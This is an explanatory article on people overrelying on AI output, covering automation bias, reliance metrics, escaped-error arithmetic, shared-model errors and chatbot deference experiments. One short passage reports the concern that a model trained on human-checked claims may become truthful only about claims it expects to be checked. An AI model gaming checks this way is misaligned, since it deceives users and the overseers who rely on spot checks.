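# Overreliance on AI in professional decisions: the risk of assuming that its output is correct

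## What is overreliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or handing the system a decision it should not make. The problem arises wherever people use AI in their work, such as when an accountant lets software classify expenses, a doctor reads a scan marked by a machine, or a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents. Each of them gets an answer that is usually right and must decide each time whether to act on it. Some writers argue that the habit of assuming the answer is correct is more dangerous than the errors themselves, since an error does harm only when someone acts on it. Testing that claim requires a definition of the habit and a way to measure it, and researchers disagree about both.

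The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting AI output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The same person can accept a bad answer and then reject a good one, so a single scale from "credulous" to "sceptical" does not capture the problem.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. It is one cause of overreliance, though many writers use the two terms almost interchangeably. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, defines the bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires contrary evidence within the person's reach. Under this definition, a pilot who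 follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias only if there is something to contradict it, such as instruments that visibly disagree. The paper also separates a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. The weak form looks like negligence. A reminder to look at the evidence would do little against the strong form, which is deference, because the person has already looked.

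Overreliance on AI can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a bookkeeper uses software that assigns invoices to accounts and flags possible duplicate payments. If the software records a new delivery van as a repair and she approves the entry, although the invoice describes a vehicle purchase, she makes an error of commission. If the firm pays a supplier twice and she misses it because the software raises no flag, although both payments are on the same page of the bank statement, she makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because there is no incorrect recommendation to find. She could have checked for either error in seconds, but much AI output takes far more time, effort and knowledge to check.

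### From control rooms to cockpits

The worry is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants where engineers had replaced manual control with automatic control because it did the job better than the human operator. They then asked the operator to make sure the automatic system was working well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A computer can weigh more variables than the operator, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable, but if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear whether the operator's judgment is reliable.

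Bainbridge also cited experiments on vigilance, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined three terms that researchers still use. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, and "disuse" is neglecting or underusing it. They argued that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which become frequent when designers ignore how rare the fault is. If one reading in a thousand signals a real fault, an alarm that wrongly sounds on just 1% of normal readings will produce about ten false alarms for every true one, and operators will learn to ignore it. The third term, "abuse", is when designers and managers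 automate a function without regard to the effects on the people who work alongside it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so when an operator accepts a bad output, the problem may have started with a designer or manager.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared performance on the same task with and without a computer aid, which earlier work had not done. The fullest figures are in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never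 did.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students who had the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these (about 65%), even though accurate gauges on the screen contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

However, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. On the twelve events that the aid got wrong, they gave about six fewer correct responses than the unaided group (5.64 against 11.83). Subtracting these from the totals shows that they gave about eleven more on the 88 events that the aid handled properly (83.03 against 71.85). The abstract of the 1999 paper leads with unaided students outperforming aided ones, while the NASA report gives the aided students' higher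 total. Both results come from the same experiment, and a reader who saw only the total would conclude that the aid had simply helped.

### Trust, reliance and correctness

People often confuse trust, reliance and correctness. Trust is an attitude toward the system, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Correctness is a property of the output and does not depend on what anyone thinks of it.

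Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, drew the line between the attitude and the behaviour. Trust guides reliance, they argued, without fully determining it, because other things intervene: an operator may trust a system and have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They call trust that exceeds a system's real capability "overtrust", and they use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability. (In most work on forecasting and AI, calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right.)

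The flight experiments suggest that people can overrely on an aid without overtrusting it. Skitka's aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, although it announced 94% of events, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between belief and action among professional pilots. In simulated flights, virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, but on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

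More recent work with language models has found only a loose link between attitude and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to rely on the system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A firm that surveys its staff about their trust in AI tools will learn rather little about how often they accept a wrong answer.

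How often people follow AI advice doesn't show whether they rely on it too much unless we also know whether the advice is correct. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that following AI advice is usually rational because the advice is usually good, so someone who accepts nearly everything from a very accurate system may be behaving sensibly. They therefore asked people about tiny visual details in films, which their chosen model almost always got wrong, so that sensible delegation could not explain why people deferred to it.

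*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Without a correct answer, researchers can't count wrong outputs. They can only use the other half of the definition of overreliance, which is whether the person should have handed over the decision at all. Accuracy scores don't measure that.

### What an average conceals

Where correct answers exist, the obvious test is to compare people's accuracy with and without the AI. The flight simulator example suggested a problem with this test, which round numbers make clearer. Suppose a professional faces 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

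| Correct answers | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 56 (70%) | 12 (60%) | 68 |
| Person with AI | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76 |
| AI alone | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 |

Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 76%, but accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong falls from 60% to 20%. A manager who read only the last column would miss this decline and call the tool a success. The detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, is 4 in 20. The other 16 are escaped errors, which pass review and lead to action. The reviewer also makes eight false overrides, replacing a correct AI output with a wrong answer.

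The average hides this because it weights each column by its number of cases. When the AI is right in 80% of cases, a gain of one percentage point where it is right (the left-hand column) offsets a loss of four points where it is wrong (the middle column). If the person had caught none of the AI's errors, the total would still have been 72, four better than working alone. With an AI that is right in 95% of cases, the ratio rises to nineteen to one. The more accurate the AI, the less an overall score shows about whether people catch its mistakes.

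*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, added written explanations to AI advice and scored how often participants relied on the advice appropriately. The score rose by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

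### Two fractions in place of one average

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is a large improvement, but it does not show what the person would have answered without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each participant answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They compute two fractions from these sequences.

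Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice:

(started wrong, AI right, ended right) / (started wrong, AI right)

Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice:

(started right, AI wrong, ended right) / (started right, AI wrong)

We can apply these measures to the 100 cases if we assume that the person's first answers match the "person alone" row and that the person never abandons an answer the AI has confirmed. Where the AI was right, the person started wrong in 24 cases and switched to the AI's answer in 16, so relative AI reliance is 16/24, or 67%. Where the AI was wrong, the person started right in 12 cases and kept that answer in 4, so relative self-reliance is 4/12, or 33%.

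Both fractions leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This removes eight of the 16 escaped errors, in which the AI confirmed a wrong answer the person already had. In the other eight, the AI drew the person away from a right answer. Relative self-reliance is therefore more useful to a psychologist studying how the AI affected the person's judgment, while the detection rate is more useful to a client, who is affected by all 16 wrong decisions.

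The two fractions should be read together. Relative AI reliance ignores wrong advice, so someone who accepts everything scores 100%, while relative self-reliance ignores correct advice, so someone who never follows the AI also scores 100% on that measure. The two can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given example-based explanations were better at accepting correct advice than people given feature-based explanations, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people given no explanation.

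Reading the two measures together can also reveal underreliance, the less expected failure. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right on half of the selected items. When the AI gave no explanations, participants mainly underrelied on it. They resisted wrong advice 71.87% of the time but took correct advice only 29.59% of the time.

Schemmer and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" more strictly than the usual case-by-case definition does. They require the person and the AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The professional in the 100 cases would not meet this standard, because 76 is higher than 68 but lower than 80.

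Many studies still report cruder figures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Agreement alone cannot show overreliance. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a reviewer who accepts all 80 right answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones agrees with it 80% of the time. A reviewer who rejects 20 of the right answers and accepts all 20 wrong ones also agrees with it 80% of the time, despite catching none of its errors. A switching rate has the same defect, because it counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right.

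Studies also define overreliance differently, so two studies could report different rates from identical behaviour. For example, when the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the older convention in Raees and Papangelis's review counts a case of overreliance, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues does not count the case at all.

The better measures also require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's advice, which doesn't happen in many workplaces. A lawyer who opens a contract that an AI has already drafted has no earlier version of her own to compare with it. Asking her to write one first would make the comparison possible, but it would probably also change her behaviour, because answering first is a standard form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Participants answered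 first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so the results may understate overreliance among people who see the AI's answer straight away. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants or crowd workers, who had little of a professional's training or stake in getting the decision right.

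## Why might assuming correctness be more dangerous than the errors themselves?

The popular version of the argument is that people correct AI's visible failures but miss its believable ones. The data scientist Stephen Sarpong Lartey makes this argument with two examples in Modern Ghana's *The Biggest Risk With AI May Not Be What It Gets Wrong* (2026). The first is a driverless Waymo taxi that drove into oncoming traffic in Austin, Texas. The mistake made headlines, and people asked whether such cars were ready for the road. The second is an imagined student who asks an AI for ten facts and gets ten answers, one of which is wrong. The wrong one looks as convincing as the others, so the student may never find out.

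The taxi is an imperfect example because it had no driver to step in. Its mistake became obvious only once it was in the wrong lane. Noticing an error can prevent harm only before a person or machine acts on the output.

In *When the Machine Is Usually Right* (2026), Adam Stein focuses on whether users can check an AI's answers. He describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the confident answer and sends an email based on it. The worker doesn't know what a sound legal answer looks like and may have no way of telling later that something went wrong. Stein argues that pilots and doctors who trusted their machines too much at least had professional standards to judge the machines by, whereas AI has "democratized automation bias" by extending it to people who have no such standards.

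OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that hallucinations (plausible falsehoods produced by a language model) can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Users learn to trust a model on subjects they know, where they can see that its answers are good, and may then trust it on subjects they don't know. For example, a doctor who has tested a chatbot on medicine may then trust it about tax.

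Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a broader version of this problem the "accuracy paradox". Part of the paradox is that users wrongly conclude from a system's overall accuracy that a particular answer is right, and so verify less. Carnat (2024), in *Human, all too human*, likewise argues that a purely technical fix for hallucination can make overreliance worse. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem to the form of the output. A search engine returned a list of documents for the user to judge, while a chatbot returns one finished answer. They see the danger less in the errors than in how such systems "succeed precisely by making evaluation optional".

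These arguments differ in detail, but most of them fit the following outline:

1. An AI error does harm only if someone acts on it.
2. People catch the obvious errors, so the errors they act on are mostly believable ones, which they could find only by checking.
3. People who assume that the output is correct do not check it.
4. As an AI makes fewer errors, its users become more likely to assume that its output is correct.
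5. A more accurate AI can therefore do as much harm as a less accurate one, or more.
6. So the assumption of correctness is more dangerous than the errors.

Whether people check less as AI improves is a question for experiments. Even if they do, the argument shows only that assuming correctness contributes to the harm and can cancel out an improvement in accuracy, not that it is more dangerous than the errors themselves.

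### The arithmetic of escaped errors

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test:

harm = N × e × (1 − d) × c

Here N is the number of outputs that people act on, e is the AI's error rate, d is the detection rate, and c is the average cost of an undetected error. The formula leaves out false overrides, which are a downside of reviewing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses almost the same expression, without the cost term, for errors that reviewers miss in places such as patent offices, courts and academic journals.

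Suppose an accountancy firm uses AI to classify 1,000 expenses a year. Its old AI gets 10% of them wrong, and the reviewers catch 70% of the errors. The firm then buys a better AI, which gets only 4% wrong, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20% of the errors. The number of uncaught errors rises from 30 a year to 32.

| | Errors | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, 70% caught | 100 | 70 | 30 |
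| New AI, 70% caught | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| New AI, 20% caught | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| New AI, none caught | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The new AI does slightly more harm than the old one, because 32 errors get past the reviewers instead of 30. It makes 60 fewer errors, but the reviewers would have caught 42 of those anyway, so its greater accuracy prevents only 18 from getting through. The reviewers also now catch a smaller share of errors, so they miss 20 that they would once have caught.

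The firm's managers would probably think that things had improved, because the errors they know about are the ones reviewers catch, and those fall from 70 a year to 8. Naito makes the same point about institutions in general, which can respond only to the errors they observe. The firm's example is the best support for Lartey's worry about unnoticed mistakes, since those increase while the number of caught errors falls.

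However, the example depends on a very steep fall in detection. If the reviewers had caught 25% of the new AI's errors, 30 would have escaped, the same as before. At any higher detection rate, the new AI would have been an improvement. In general, a switch from an AI with error rate e₁ and detection rate d₁ to one with e₂ and d₂ increases the harm per output only if

e₂ × (1 − d₂) > e₁ × (1 − d₁)

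Halving the error rate therefore helps unless the share of errors that reviewers miss more than doubles.

### Why the paradox has a limit

At worst, nobody checks the output, and the share of outputs that are undetected errors equals the AI's error rate. An AI with an error rate below 3% is therefore safer without review than the firm's old AI was with review.

The argument that assuming correctness is more dangerous than the errors themselves is weaker for reviewers who barely checked in the first place than for conscientious ones who become careless, because poor reviewers have little vigilance to lose. In Skitka's flight simulator, students followed about 65% of the wrong directives. If an improved aid had cut the number of wrong directives by more than 35%, the students would have followed fewer of them even if they had stopped checking completely.

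It also describes a stage that may pass as AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that detection falls in proportion to the error rate, so that reviewers catch 70% of errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 35% when it is wrong 5% of the time. As the error rate falls from 10%, the number of errors reviewers miss rises from 30 per 1,000 outputs to a peak of about 36, at an error rate of around 7%. It then drops, returning to 30 at about 4.3% and reaching about 9 at 1%. A firm that upgraded its AI every year could therefore miss more errors for a time, but eventually fewer than when it started.

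*Beyond Accuracy* includes a warning that even 0.1% or 0.2% of wrong answers would be a serious problem in fields such as law and medicine, because users would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. That difficulty is real, but an unchecked AI with an error rate of 0.2% lets through only 2 errors per 1,000 outputs. Each would have to do 15 times as much harm as one of the old AI's uncaught errors for the total harm to be the same. That is possible if the remaining errors are unusually serious, or if people have stopped preparing for failure, but it needs separate evidence. Li and colleagues also state that they are not arguing against better accuracy.

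### What happens when people use AI more

People usually use a better AI more, so total harm can rise even if each output is safer. If the accountancy firm bought an AI with a 2% error rate, stopped checking, and used it for 5,000 decisions instead of 1,000, it would have 100 escaped errors a year instead of 30. Naito gives a similar example. If AI triples the number of applications a regulator receives, and better screening halves the regulator's error rate, the regulator will still approve 50% more harmful applications.

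Volume does increase on this scale. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. To keep total errors constant, errors per paper would have to fall by 19% at the low end and 47% at the high end. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

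A higher volume of work can also cause reviewers to miss more errors, because their time is limited. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The examiners may have trusted the applications no more than before, but they had less time to check them, and a reminder to be sceptical would not have changed that.

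In an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito drew the stronger conclusion that improvements in AI cannot offset the growth in output, because the error rate never reaches zero. This doesn't follow, because if output doubles and the share of errors that escape halves, the number of escaped errors stays the same, even though that share is still above zero. The later paper makes the more defensible claim that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

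A larger total number of errors is also not necessarily a worse outcome. If a clinic reads three times as many scans with half the error rate, it will misread 50% more scans but also correctly read many that nobody would otherwise have looked at. Where AI replaces human work, the relevant comparison is with the errors people made before.

### Is either factor "the" cause?

One objection to the argument is that assuming an answer is correct does no harm when it is correct. Harm requires both an error and a person who fails to catch it. The formula multiplies the two, so the harm can't be attributed to one rather than the other. With the old AI, the firm could cut escaped errors from 30 to 15 either by halving the error rate to 5% or by halving the share of errors its reviewers miss, from 30% to 15%.

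Defenders of the argument can reply that a false belief about accuracy does harm even when the number of errors stays the same. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates this effect. An AI reviewer checked AI drafts against company financial statements and could look up one line at a time. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, while a single lookup caught about a third. The true error rate was 30%, but when the experimenters told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. The drafts had just as many errors as before, so any additional errors the reviewer missed were due to the false belief. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly people would respond.

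A more radical reply is that uncritical acceptance can do harm even when the AI makes no errors. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes scientists who use AI tools and come to believe they understand the world better than they do. A scientist might mistake a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy for an explanation of it. Researchers across a whole field might study only the questions AI tools handle well and believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis. Messeri and Crockett argue that better models or fewer hallucinations would not remove these illusions, and that more convincing tools might make them worse.

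If they are right, the formula is incomplete, because it gives zero harm whenever the error rate is zero. But their evidence is indirect. They cite experiments in which people overestimated their own knowledge after looking up explanations on the internet, and students did the same after answering test questions with AI help. These experiments support the claim that access to answers can inflate a person's sense of understanding. The claim that this will narrow science as a whole is a forecast. That harm also differs from a wrongly classified expense or a missed diagnosis, so someone could accept the forecast and still believe that accuracy matters most for everyday decisions.

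### Fewer errors or more vigilance?

Even if both factors matter equally in the formula, one may take much less effort to change. When a developer fixes an error in a model, every user benefits without having to concentrate harder, whereas vigilance takes effort with every output. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 expense classifications takes about 83 hours, and checking the same number next year will take another 83. This is a strong reason to work on the errors first.

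The accountancy firm can't retrain the model, though. It can choose a different supplier or change how its staff review the output, so the detection rate may be the easier factor for the firm to change. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* notes that some organisations may even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Under the formula, this makes sense only if the better AI would reduce detection enough to outweigh its greater accuracy.

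Reducing errors also helps less than it seems to if the remaining errors are in claims that people are unlikely to check. Developers train a model to be truthful by having human workers check its claims. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that if the model can predict which claims the workers are likely to check, this training may make it truthful only about those.

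Suppose that 70 of the old AI's 100 errors are of a kind that reviewers always catch and the other 30 are of a kind that they never catch. If the developer eliminates 60 of the catchable errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but reviewers still miss the same 30. The detection rate falls from 70% to 25% (10 out of 40), although the reviewers are as careful as before. A fall in detection after an upgrade therefore does not by itself show that people have become complacent.

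Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reading more carefully. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, calls the rate at which people catch incorrect output "the most critical" one, but notes that it depends on the type of error. A lawyer can discover a nonexistent case by looking up the citation in a legal database, but can discover that the AI left out a controlling precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to the gap. Such omissions may be common. Naito cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found omissions in 3.45% of cases and hallucinations in 1.47%. Where omissions are the main danger, telling people to trust AI less will achieve little unless they also have time to redo the work.

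Developers can make an AI's errors easier to detect as well as less frequent. *The Checking Problem* (2026) suggests that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. It advises buyers to ask whether a tool can signal when it is likely to be wrong and whether they can trace its citations. An AI that links each statement to a specific page could cause far less harm than a rival with the same error rate, because users can check its statements in seconds.

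### When many people use the same model

Different professionals make different mistakes, so a second opinion often exposes the first person's error. This protection weakens if everyone consults the same AI. Researchers call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out across a region. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring system can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would.

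Suppose 100 firms each ask an AI the same tax question, and each has a 3% chance of getting and accepting a wrong answer. If their errors are independent, about three firms will be wrong, and there will almost never be more than ten. If they all use one model and receive the same answer, there is a 97% chance that none will be wrong and a 3% chance that all 100 will be. Sharing a model leaves the average number of errors at three.

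The difference matters when simultaneous errors do more harm than separate ones. One bank that misjudges an economic risk may fail without much wider damage, but a hundred banks that misjudge it together could cause a crisis. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* raises this possibility. In the formula, shared errors increase c. They can also reduce d, because a firm that compares its answer with a competitor's will see the same answer. But once somebody discovers a shared error, the developer may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

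Checking one AI model's output with another helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When two models make the same error, a firm that uses one to check the other would see no disagreement.

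Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been rightly excluded because they were unsuitable for the job.

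The 60% figure also needs careful interpretation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they include. Wrong answers to an exam question are rarely equally tempting, so people who reasoned independently might also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. There is good evidence that models share errors, but it doesn't show how much more often they do so than members of a profession who all learned from the same textbooks.

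### A conditional version of the claim

Assuming that an AI's output is correct is more dangerous than the errors themselves in some jobs, but not in all. Misplaced trust is the more important problem to fix in a job if people could catch many more errors at a reasonable cost, and if a more accurate AI would lead them to catch so many fewer that most of the gain in accuracy would be lost. This could be true at a firm whose staff have stopped opening the citations in AI-written memos. It is unlikely to be true where the AI's errors are mostly omissions, or where its unchecked output already contains fewer errors than the old, reviewed work did.

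An organisation can find out which situation it is in. It can estimate the error rate by having someone redo a random sample of the AI's work from scratch. It can estimate the detection rate by inserting known errors into the material reviewers see, which Naito recommends as a periodic audit. The inserted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, since reviewers who catch every misspelt name may still miss a plausible wrong figure. The accountancy firm would need to measure both rates before and after it changed systems, and count how many more decisions it had started to hand over.

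## How does wrong AI advice change the decisions of lay people?

In experiments published in 2026, lay people who received wrong AI advice usually made worse decisions than people who received no advice. The clearest evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments (they filed their hypotheses in advance) with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and controlled when a chatbot was right.

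The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right, 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, 14 points less.

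These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect when unopened, its effect when opened was about twice as large, with a gain of 46 points and a loss of 27.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to see more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

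Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps control of the reasoning. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) attributes the danger in the experiment to people's deference to AI rather than to AI itself.

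That summary leaves out the 25-point gain, which deference also produced. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people working alone. If they had kept reacting to right and wrong answers in the same way, access to the chatbot would have done more harm than good only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time.

### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

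Press accounts give different figures for how often people followed the wrong answers. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports 80%, while Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reports 73.2%. Both figures come from the paper. The 80% figure (79.8% before rounding) covers only the first experiment, while the 73.2% figure pools all three, including participants who received rewards and feedback and therefore followed fewer wrong answers.

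Both percentages count only the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which its prepared answer was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

Neither figure measures how many mistakes the chatbot caused. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, so they can't separate these cases from those in which the chatbot changed someone's mind. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm because it is the difference between randomly assigned groups.

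The missing first answers also weaken the claim that people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but a person can think hard about a trick puzzle and still get it wrong.

### Who resists, and what helps?

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. The same difference on a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was associated with about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often and did better when it was wrong, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. In the second experiment, neither intelligence nor enjoyment of thinking predicted who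 followed the chatbot, although both did when Shaw and Nave pooled all the data.

Knowing more about chatbots may help too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, participants with greater chatbot literacy gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. They did not check the chatbot's answers more often, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

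In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed them 72.3% of the time, against 74.6% for unhurried participants. Time pressure did lower accuracy, by about 14 percentage points when participants worked alone and 13 when the chatbot was available. In the pooled data, people under time pressure also corrected wrong answers less often, and more often rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one.

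In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so general distrust of the chatbot alone does not explain the extra rejections.

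| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback raised scores in every column, but participants who received them still scored 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none. They also did much better alone than participants who received neither, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer gave them an overall advantage (63.3% with it, 64.2% without). Shaw and Nave always gave the rewards and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered more.

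### Giving up "I don't know"

People who don't know the answer to a question can often decline to answer. A bookkeeper who is unsure how to classify an invoice can leave it for a colleague, which takes a little time but prevents a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people could decline to answer any of six questions about film details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

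When participants had no AI and no money at stake, they declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With the AI, they declined between 1% and 6%. The drop was just as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to request it.

Because the AI's advice was almost always wrong, answering more questions meant making more mistakes. Without financial stakes, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2% when they did. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. The paper's abstract says confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the participants with money at stake (37.7 to 73.5) better than those without.

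In one of the experiments, with no money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% without the AI to 87% with it. Of this 47-point increase, 30 points correspond to the fall in declined questions and 17 to the fall in correct answers. The AI therefore encouraged guesses from people who would otherwise have declined, and also led some to give up answers they would have got right.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the same experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among those with the AI, these incentives raised accuracy from 11% to 16% and the share of declined questions from 2% to 8%, and participants asked for advice less often. But participants with the same incentives and no AI declined 41% of the questions. These results imply an average loss of about 6 cents per question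 with the AI and about half a cent without it.

The participants didn't know the AI was unreliable, so its unreliability alone doesn't make this deference unreasonable. If AI had given them good answers on other subjects, they had some reason to expect a good answer about films. The experiments show that people failed to recognise a subject on which the AI was weak, which is a more modest finding than deference to an AI they knew was bad.

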